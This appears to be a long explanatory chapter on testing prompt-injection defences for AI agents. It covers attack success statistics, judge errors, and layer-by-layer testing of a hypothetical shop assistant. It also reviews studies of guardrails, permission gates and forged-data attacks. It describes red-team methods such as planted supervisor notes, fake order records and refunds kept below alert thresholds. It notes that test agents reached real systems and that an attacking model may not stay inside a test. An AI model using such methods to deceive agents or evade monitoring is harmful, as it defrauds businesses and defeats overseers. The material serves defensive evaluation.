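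Small tests prove little, even when the score looks excellent. Attackers broke one of the 14 computer-use scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 0.2% to 34%. If they had broken none, the upper bound would still have been 19%.

These bounds hold only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks. An adaptive attacker breaks that assumption by searching for an attack that works. Nobody had adapted the browsing attacks to Opus 5 or to auto mode. According to the Opus 4.8 card, red teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on other models. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up a contest for people to attack the new model directly.

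The zero result is also better evidence about auto mode than about Opus 5. On another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, the same attacks succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without guardrails and in none with auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits the model in its headline but explains that the result depends on auto mode.

A September retest of Opus 5 shows how much a better attacker can change the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes new coding results for Opus 5, which was retested with another version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

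| Attacker and date | Success per attempt, no probes | Scenarios broken | Success per attempt, probes | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The same attacker did better in September partly because Anthropic had begun testing with filters that pass suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model produced 57% of the valid answers in the second row. But the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Nobody could have predicted a 91% success rate from a confidence interval around July's 0.56%.

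Anthropic considers the stronger test very generous to the attacker, who practises on the same 40 scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. This is a good reason not to treat 91% as a forecast.

The stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts on the whole system, but in none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filters had already sent the requests that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8, so the remaining requests are not a random sample, and the 0.11% upper bound that a random sample of that size would give does not apply. A customer who uses the whole system faces the 57% success rate, or 13% with the probes switched on.

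### How does a small rate become many incidents?

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so to judge the risk, an owner also needs to estimate how many attacks will arrive. The shop receives 200 emails a day, or 73,000 a year. If one in a thousand contains an attack, the shop receives 73 attacks a year. It should then expect about one successful attack every seven years at a success rate of 0.2%, and three or four a year at 4.7%.

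Large companies cannot rely on such small numbers. If a developer's customers process a billion emails and the same share are attacks, a 0.2% success rate means 2,000 successes. The average also doesn't show whether the successes come from only a few emails. A 0.2% rate could mean that each attack email has a small chance of working on any agent, or that one in 500 works on every agent. In the second case, an attacker could find that email by testing on a private copy of the agent and then, as Anthropic notes, send it to a thousand inboxes.

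The shop's estimate also assumes that attackers don't learn from one another. If someone publishes a working trick for getting refunds, the number of attacks and their success rate will rise together.

### What if the judge is wrong?

Small rates are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

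*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If the true attack success rate is 0.2% and the judge counts every success but also counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 1.2%, six times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge counts just 0.5% of failures as successes, at random, it would report at least one success in 63% of perfectly secure scenarios after 200 attempts at each. Testers should therefore read every reported success, which is usually feasible when there are few.

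Missed successes are harder to find, because somebody would have to read the attempts marked as failures. For the browsing test in its Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge. Anthropic accepted that Haiku would count some failures as successes, because it missed almost no real successes. Later browsing tests used a program that checks whether the harmful action took place. A program is more reliable for actions such as sending a payment, but one that searches for an exact address could miss an address that the agent had split over several lines.

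Anthropic and Gray Swan also found and corrected grading mistakes in the benchmark behind Opus 4.5's published figures. The Opus 4.6 card lists Opus 4.5's attack success rate at a hundred attempts as 16.5%, compared with the 63% reported earlier by The Decoder. Better grading may explain only part of the difference, because the two figures may cover different attacks. The 16.5% covers only indirect prompt injection. The Opus 4.5 card has one chart for indirect prompt injection and another that also includes direct injection and jailbreaks, and The Decoder does not identify which chart its 63% came from.

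Errors in a test's set-up can matter as much as errors in judging. In September, Gray Swan found that tests labelled "without thinking" had left thinking switched on for Anthropic's newer models. Opus 5's reported attack success rate in computer-use tests without thinking rose from 0.39% in the July card to 3.57% after the correction. The September tests also allowed requests to pass to older models, so the correction may not account for the whole rise.

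The denominator of an attack success rate also needs checking, because an agent that gets lost before it reaches a planted instruction has not resisted the attack. In some browsing tests, Anthropic therefore counted only the attacks that the agent encountered. It later chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack.

### Severity, false alarms and lost usefulness

A success rate usually counts a silly reply and a leaked home address as one success each. Suppose a new guardrail at the shop reduces successful pranks from 20 to 5 but leaves address leaks at two. Successful attacks fall by 68%, but the most serious harm is as common as before. The shop should report its rates separately for each kind of harm. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic states that it checked the successful browsing attacks by hand and found them all to be in low-severity scenarios. That is useful, but readers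 would learn more from a description of each attack.

A guardrail's performance also depends on the share of genuine messages it blocks. Suppose a guardrail at the shop catches 90% of the 73 attacks a year and wrongly flags 1% of genuine emails. It would catch about 66 attacks and raise about 730 false alarms, so only one alert in twelve would be real, and employees would soon learn to click past the alerts.

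Anthropic reduced its guardrails' false alarms by a factor of 15 with Opus 4.6. A similar improvement at the shop would leave about 49 false alarms a year, and more than half of the alerts would be real. Security fell slightly, with attackers breaking three of 389 scenarios in the browsing test, up from one with the old guardrails. Many owners would accept that trade-off, since staff are more likely to act on alerts that are usually right.

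A defence can also make an application less useful without blocking anything. In the September version of the 15-attempt benchmark, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.1 in about half of the coding runs. These runs all contained attacks, so honest programmers may see the switch much less often, but when it happens they will get an older model's work. An owner should measure how many ordinary tasks the application completes with the defence on and off, as the tests of PIGuard and CaMeL did.

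### How long does it take an expert?

Testers can also measure how much work an attack takes. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, in two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the time rose 40-fold, from ten minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one. Specialists cost nearly $140 an hour in *Render Before Reading*. At that rate, the cost of finding a jailbreak would have risen from about $23 to about $1,000.

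Measuring the effort an attack takes can show progress that a success rate would miss. The Institute's experts eventually broke both models, so a test that recorded only whether they succeeded would have scored the two the same. The price of an attack is also easier than a success rate to compare with what an attacker stands to gain.

However, search times depend heavily on luck. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. If two models were equally hard to break, one search on each would still show a 40-fold or greater increase about once in 41 comparisons. This is only a rough guide, since real experts learn as they go, but it is a reason to have several people search each model. Results should also include the testers who ran out of time. If two testers succeed after three and nine hours and three others give up after ten, averaging only the successes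 gives six hours, which makes the system look too weak.

The effort an attack takes also depends on what the attacker is asking for, because developers protect some subjects far more than others. Anthropic protects against chemical and biological weapons requests with real-time filters, payments for people who report weaknesses, and procedures for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. It does much less to stop a model from approving an undeserved refund. The shop therefore can't use the seven hours needed for a biological jailbreak to estimate how long its own refund policy would last.

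Attackers can avoid most of this work by sharing jailbreaks. If the person who spent seven hours finding one posts it and a thousand people use it, the average is about 25 seconds of work per person. The developer may fix the weakness once the jailbreak is public, so the time it takes to repair a defence matters as well as the time it takes to break it. Automated attacks can also replace expert time. In 2026 the Institute published one that found jailbreaks against leading developers' filters.

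The specialists in *Render Before Reading* found a working prompt injection strategy about every 22 minutes, but some strategies may have been variations on others, and many probably worked against the model that was easiest to attack. A better measure for an application's owner would be how long each tester takes to first succeed against that application.

### What should a trustworthy result state?

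A test report should make clear what the testers attacked, how hard they tried and how they counted. The table shows invented results that the shop might report after testing its defences against the stranger who wants a customer's address. The testers wrote 12 versions of the stranger's story.

| What to state | The shop's report |
|---|---|
| System | The assistant as customers meet it, with the model version, system prompt, guardrail and permission gates listed |
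| Attacker | Two testers who knew the customer's name and one recent purchase, but not the system prompt |
| Adaptation | The testers read each reply and rewrote the next email; they had not practised on a copy |
| Budget | 20 emails for each version of the story, 240 in total, over one week |
| Successes | 6 of 240 emails (2.5%), in 2 of 12 versions (17%) |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval of 2% to 48% for the share of versions broken, if the 12 are typical |
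| Distribution | Five of the six leaks came from one version |
| Comparison | 7 emails succeeded in the same 2 versions with the guardrail off |
| Judge | A program searched the replies for the address, and a person read all of them and found one leak that the program had missed |
| Severity | Five replies contained a full address and one contained only the town |
| Side effects | The guardrail blocked 4 of 400 genuine old emails; the assistant handled 371 correctly, or 374 with the guardrail off |
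| Not tested | Phone calls, attachments and the address field in the order database |

The shop could truthfully advertise that its assistant resists 97.5% of attacks, but the rest of the report would be more useful to its owner. The guardrail made almost no difference, and most of the leaks came from one story, in which the stranger claimed to have a new email address. Code that checks the sender's address against the order would prevent these leaks, however many times the stranger rewrote the story.

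## How is a deployed application tested from end to end?

In the invented test of the shop's assistant, six of 240 emails (2.5%) obtained a customer's address. The owner should also find out what stopped the other 234, because the success rate doesn't show this. If the guardrail blocked most of them, the shop is relying on a filter that attackers can learn to evade. If the model didn't follow their instructions, the AI developer's next update could make them work.

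Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, worked out which layer stopped each attack by recording everything that passed between an agent and its model. Han tested 15 combinations of agent software and model, attacking each 60 times with messages from another agent that were meant to make the target install a program for stealing files. In 50% of the 900 attempts the model did nothing harmful, and in 14% it began the harmful task but did not finish it. In 9% the model did everything the attacker wanted, but the agent's ordinary software blocked the result. The other 27% of attempts succeeded.

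The software therefore blocked only 82 (25%) of the 325 attempts in which the model had fully complied, a figure that cannot be worked out from the 27% success rate alone. Success also depended on the agent software, with attacks on the same five models succeeding in 12% of attempts on an agent called Hermes and 45% on Claude Code. Hermes labels messages from other agents as untrusted before the model reads them, and Han found in follow-up tests that such labels helped models recognise attacks. Han designed the attacks to produce a mixture of outcomes, so the 27% is not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

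### One email through seven layers

Suppose a customer who has received an $80 order emails the shop to claim a refund, saying the parcel never came. The email includes a passage written to look like a supervisor's note approving the refund. The testers send this email to a staging copy, a private duplicate of the assistant that has the same model, instructions and tools but uses invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. The table shows how they can test each layer.

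| Layer | What to test | Testers' access | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Every route by which outsiders' text reaches the assistant | A customer's account, and a list of everything the model can read | Outsiders' text reaches the model without passing the guardrail. |
| Guardrail | Many versions of the note, and genuine complaints | The filter itself, with its scores | It passes the note or blocks an honest customer. |
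| Model | The same emails with the guardrail off | The full text the model receives and every action it requests | It requests the refund, even if a later layer blocks it. |
| Permission gate | Forbidden refunds, sent straight to the gate | The gate's code and rules | It allows a refund that its rules forbid, or its rules allow one that the written policy forbids. |
| Human confirmation | Undeserved refunds mixed with genuine ones | The approval window that employees see | An employee approves an undeserved refund. |
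| Monitoring | One large theft and many small ones | None at first, then the alert rules | No alert goes out, or it goes out too late. |
| Response | A drill that begins with an alert | The procedures that staff really use | Staff cannot stop further refunds or find the affected orders quickly. |

The first row would show that the address field in the order database is not scanned. It also keeps the later numbers from being misleading, because an email that no employee asks the assistant to handle has not tested the model.

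Testing the permission gate takes no skill at persuading models. Testers can request refunds of $100.00 and $100.01, or send two requests for the same order at the same instant to see whether the code approves both before recording either. Flaws like these can make every other layer irrelevant. Constantin describes one that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, and that a test made up of hostile emails would never have found. Claude for Chrome starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could therefore fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail.

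### Why test the layers both alone and together?

Wang and colleagues recommend testing each safeguard both by itself and in the finished product, because a strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another. They also warn that two safeguards may be no better than one if they miss the same attacks. If one safeguard misses a share *a* of attacks, another misses a share *b*, and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses a share *ab*. But if every attack that gets past the better safeguard also gets past the other, the pair misses as many as the better one alone.

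Real data fall between these extremes. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) analyse Microsoft's contest to attack an email assistant. They reran several guardrails on 25,323 emails that had made the assistant send an unauthorised message. One guardrail was a text classifier. Another, TaskTracker, looks for changes in a model's internal states after the model reads an email, and the team tried it with Phi-3 and the newer Phi-4. The last column below is calculated from the individual results.

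| Guardrail | Attacks missed | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 39.6% | |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 23.9% | |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 11.9% | |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 7.3% | 2.8% |

The text classifier missed far more attacks than the older TaskTracker did. But it was almost as useful when paired with the newer TaskTracker, because it works differently and its misses overlapped less with the newer TaskTracker's. An owner who chose a second guardrail by its individual score would not have seen this.

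A guardrail and a model can also complement each other. In the contest's first round, about 183,000 emails triggered a guardrail and 180,000 did not. The assistant tried to send a message in response to 19% of the emails that triggered a guardrail, but only 4% of those that did not. Text bland enough to get past a guardrail seems to be worse at directing a model. The comparison is rough because these totals mix two models and several defences. Still, it suggests that multiplying the guardrail's miss rate by the model's overall failure rate would overstate the danger. Testers need the model's failure rate on the emails that got past the guardrail.

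Fewer than 1% of the contest's emails passed every stage, but persistent attackers did much better. On a level where the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini eventually beat the text classifier, 32% beat a guardrail made from a prompted language model, and 17% beat all the defences at once. The combined guardrails missed only 0.2% of saved emails, but that figure counts individual emails that nobody had revised, whereas the teams could keep revising theirs.

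The shop can switch each of its five layers on and off in a staging copy, which gives 32 combinations, but it doesn't need to test them all. One run with every layer on and five runs, each with a different layer off, would show most of what each layer contributes. These runs miss the value of two layers that stop the same attacks, because switching off either one alone makes no difference and both look useless. If two layers appear to add nothing, the shop should switch them off together before removing either.

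### What can an attacker do with permitted actions?

Guardrails and training change how often an attack works, and testers can only estimate that rate. A permission gate consists of explicit rules, so testers may be able to prove that it blocks an action. Shkolnikov checked every case in a small set of rules and proved that untrusted text could never authorise an action. Shkolnikov could only measure, however, how often such text distorted the model's answers. If the rules and the code are correct, a forbidden action cannot happen, and an attacker can do harm only through actions that the gate permits.

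At the shop, the assistant may look up any order and reply to any customer. Each action is harmless by itself, but together they can send someone's address to a stranger. The assistant may also refund $80 to the original card, whether or not the parcel arrived. Testers can therefore go through the permitted actions and ask what would happen if an attacker chose their details or their order.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules from the user's request that determine which tool calls an agent may make. After each call, the model may propose new rules based on what the agent has learned. A program then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the current rules forbid. If they wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. If they would, somebody has to approve the change, unless the owner has set Progent to approve or reject all such changes.

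On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though it approved every expansion automatically. Automatic approval leaves much of the security to the model that proposes the rules, since nothing stops a bad proposal. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, but the share could be much higher at the shop, where the customer's email usually determines what the assistant has to do. Honest and fraudulent complaints would both lead to a request for permission to make a refund.

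In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have tested gates of this kind mostly with static attacks. They propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the gate's rules and can try to forge the source of a piece of data, persuade the person who approves actions, or leak information through side effects such as error messages. The testers would also record how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often it asks for approval.

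The study also reports a small experiment on Progent, using an agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The adaptive attack tried to fool the model that writes Progent's rules by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. The table gives attack success rates per case, averaged over three runs.

| Application | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
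|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the static one on average, probably because its softer wording was less persuasive to the agent, so the result is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. The last application provides no evidence about Progent, because no attack succeeded there even without it. Progent also lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Most importantly for the shop, Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that used only permitted actions, though they name this as the next experiment.

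CaMeL uses separate models to plan and to read untrusted text, and it tracks where each value came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL's rules about where values may go were switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Switching the rules on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Splitting the work between two models was not enough on its own, so a test should confirm that the rules are switched on in the deployed product.

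Some attacks are outside the scope of such rules. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever a document says, the document's author chooses the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that CaMeL and three other systems all leave cases like this unsolved, and treats them as a limit of the whole approach. The shop faces the same problem when an employee asks the assistant to deal with a complaint. Ma and colleagues found that Progent and two similar gates kept the attack success rate at or below 11% even on such vague requests, largely because the gates often allowed the agent only to read. Under that policy, the shop's assistant could not issue any refunds, whether fraudulent or legitimate.

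A series of actions can also be harmful when every step is permitted. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's rules as "temporally local", meaning that they cover only a short stretch of the agent's activity. The shop's gate has this weakness, because a $45 refund is within the rules even if it is the twenty-second that day. Testers should try sequences of actions on the gate as well as single actions.

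### When the facts are false

The customer with the $80 order could leave out the supervisor's note and forge a fact instead. The email might contain text that looks like an entry from the order database, with the parcel marked as lost. An assistant that mistakes this for a real entry will follow the shop's policy correctly and issue a refund the customer isn't owed.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the data that the agent can trust (such as a sender's address), *U* the text that outsiders can write and *X* the attacker's addition to it. The attack works if

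model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *X*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *X*, *U*),

so that the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data. In ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves as if *X* were part of *I*. Software marks the boundaries between pieces of data with punctuation, which a normal program interprets by strict rules. A language model interprets it loosely, and Choi and colleagues found that even an inexact imitation could make six models see a record that did not exist. This worked in 31% to 43% of cases for one common data format.

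The team demonstrated attacks on real products. A planted product review could make Claude in Chrome and two other web-browsing agents click "Buy Now" while trying to open more reviews. Three coding agents treated a stranger's comment as one from a project's maintainer. In July, The Hacker News reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had confirmed the attack, that the researchers had heard of no fix, and that nobody had reported criminals using it.

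Choi and colleagues then added 108 of these false-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. The table gives their success rates per case. For comparison, 935 ordinary injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, with or without added defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A guardrail looks for planted instructions. | 50.0% |
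| AlignmentCheck | A guardrail checks whether actions fit the user's request. | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan before reading untrusted text. | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Field names include a code that the attacker cannot guess. | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, normal | The gate tracks where values came from. | 23.1% |
| Progent | The gate restricts tool calls and their details. | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The gate also tracks indirect influences. | 0.0% |

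Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks, which is unsurprising because the attacks contain no instructions. AlignmentCheck had little to flag, since the agent was still doing the user's task. Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 86.5% to 36.5%. With Progent, the completion rate was 81.4%. The attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker might do better against any defence that let some through.

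The normal version of CaMeL did badly partly because of a programming mistake. When its second model extracted a value from untrusted text, the software lost the label that marked the value as untrusted, so the rules no longer applied. The design had accounted for this danger, but the code didn't implement it correctly. Even a well-designed defence therefore has to be tested as deployed.

Asking a person to confirm actions often failed as well. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click an element on the page but did not say which one. The coding agents gave reasons that sounded sensible but were based on the forged data. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a human reviewer but correctly explained only one of them.

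Microsoft recommends describing the action accurately, but the employee at the shop would also need to know that the parcel had arrived. The window might correctly show a refund of $80 to the original card and still leave that out. Ordinary code should copy the delivery status from the database into the window, without passing it through the model. The gate could use the same status to send every refund on a delivered order to a person, whatever the amount.

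To look for this weakness, testers can list every fact a decision depends on, such as the sender's address, the delivery date and earlier refunds. They then try to plant a false version of each in text that a customer can write, and compare the assistant's account with the database. A mismatch is a failure even if no refund follows, because an employee may later act on the false account.

### Would anyone notice in time?

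The shop's employees need testing too. Testers could mix ten undeserved refund requests with ninety genuine ones and see how many of each the employees approve. If they approve nine of the ten, the confirmation step takes up their time but stops few bad refunds. If they reject twenty of the genuine requests, the step is denying refunds to too many honest customers. Employees should know that such tests happen, but not when, because people who expect an attack look harder than usual. Assistants can also change their behaviour when attacks are frequent. The agent in the Hacker News email challenge became more cautious after hundreds of attacks, so testers should hide theirs among ordinary complaints.

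Wang and colleagues want red teams to attack the monitoring by trying to finish a harmful task without anyone noticing. The shop's refund group can do this by keeping each day's total refunds below the $1,000 that triggers an alert. A better alert might also count refunds on delivered orders, or new accounts that complain within a few days of each other.

When an alert does go out, the loss depends on how quickly staff respond. Suppose the group rushes and gets the assistant to make 20 fraudulent $45 refunds an hour, and the alert goes out at the 23rd refund. If staff take two hours to switch off the refund tool, another 40 refunds go through and the total loss reaches $2,835. If they take 15 minutes, the total is $1,260. A drill can measure the response time, and may reveal that the only person who knows how to switch off the tool is away.

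Planted records make detection easier. The shop can add a fictitious customer to its real database, as Han did with fake sensitive files in test agents. No legitimate email will concern this customer, so the shop can raise an alert whenever the assistant looks up the record or includes its address in a reply. A fake password in a document works the same way. A planted record helps only if attackers come across it, so it will not catch someone who asks for one particular person's address.

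### Testing as a routine

A test result applies to the version that the testers attacked. Bankr's developers, for example, left an important safeguard out of a new version before the first theft. The shop can decide in advance what to retest after each kind of change.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions | Saved attacks with the guardrail on and off, genuine old emails, and some fresh adaptive attacks |
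| New tool or data source | The threat model first, then every layer that the change affects |
| New refund limit | The permission gate and the alert thresholds |
| New approval window or new employees | The mixture of genuine and undeserved refunds |

The AI developer may also update the model without the shop asking. The shop should stay on one model version if it can, and otherwise rerun the saved attacks every week or so.

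*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a much larger version of this routine, which Google runs for its office suite, including Gmail and Docs. New attacks come from human red teams, automated attackers, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check that it is not a duplicate, catalogue it and assign someone to deal with it. A program then generates variations, and Google uses some to train its defences and the rest to test them.

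The quickest repair is to change the settings that control confirmations, web links and combinations of tools, because this doesn't require retraining a model. Retraining the filters, rewriting the prompts of model-based defences and training Gemini itself take longer. To find out whether a change helped, Google runs simulated attacks on whole applications with and without the new defence. This is a sound design that tests the layers together, but the test attacks are variations of ones already in the catalogue, so a good result may not carry over to a new kind of attack.

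Many of the outside reports come through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who find and report weaknesses. Google also invites researchers to live events where they attack features before release. Bounties attract people with ideas a company's own testers may not have had, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. It can rise because the product got worse, the reward went up, or more people started looking.

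An unclaimed reward is slightly more informative. If the shop offers $2,000 for the fictitious customer's address and skilled people try for three months without success, the attack would probably take an outsider more than a few hours. If nobody tried, the shop has learned nothing, so it should count the attempts. It should also run the bounty on a staging copy, with test accounts and written rules about what participants may do.

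### Do continuous programmes reduce successful attacks?

The published evidence is encouraging but limited. Gavish reports that training Gemini on new attacks lowered their success rate, but gives no figures. Similar training at OpenAI made its newest model very resistant to the attacker it had trained against, but much less resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

The email contest comes closer to a real test. After its first round, the organisers used what they had learned to improve the defences, then invited people to attack again for five weeks. No second-round email got past GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were used together. The attacks had not become easier to detect, since the original text classifier caught 60% of the successful message-sending attacks from the first round but only 43% of those from the second.

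However, the organisers changed at least six things at once. They updated the text classifier and the models behind TaskTracker, rewrote the instructions of the model-based guardrail, added defensive instructions for the assistant, removed special characters from emails, and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which changes helped. The second round also had about a quarter as many submissions and left out the two levels in which the assistant searched for emails on a topic. The results show that a well-resourced team can make one simple assistant much harder to attack in a few weeks, but not how long the improvement would last.

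The owner of a live product would want to know whether real incidents became rarer. A company could publish the number of confirmed incidents per million emails and estimate how many it misses, perhaps by planting attacks. It could also hire new testers each year with the same budget and compare how long they take to succeed. Returning testers may succeed faster only because they remember the product.

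### Keeping the test under control

Testers need permission from everyone whose systems they will attack. The shop can authorise attacks on its own instructions, code and staff, but the model belongs to an AI developer, and other companies run the email and payment services. These companies' terms may forbid some tests or require notice. Google suspended the agent's account during the email challenge because it received so many messages. In many countries, breaking into someone else's computer can be a crime even if the aim is only to find weaknesses. A written agreement should therefore list the systems, dates, methods and spending limit, and name someone who can stop the test at any hour.

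Tests should use invented customers instead of real ones where possible. But the shop needs real old emails to measure false alarms, and these contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. It can remove such details first, limit who sees the emails and delete the copies afterwards. Logs need the same care, because a record of everything the model reads will include any personal data in that text. A tester who reaches a real customer's record by accident should stop, report it and keep no copy.

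An automated attacker needs stricter limits than a human one, since it can make thousands of attempts before anyone reviews them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had let some of its test agents reach real outside systems.

An attacking model may not obey an instruction to stay inside the test, so the setup should make it impossible to leave. The shop can run its attacker on a separate network that reaches only the staging copy, with its own passwords, a spending cap and an email server that delivers only to test inboxes. Before each run, someone on that network should try to open an outside website and send an email to a private account. If either attempt works, the run should not start.
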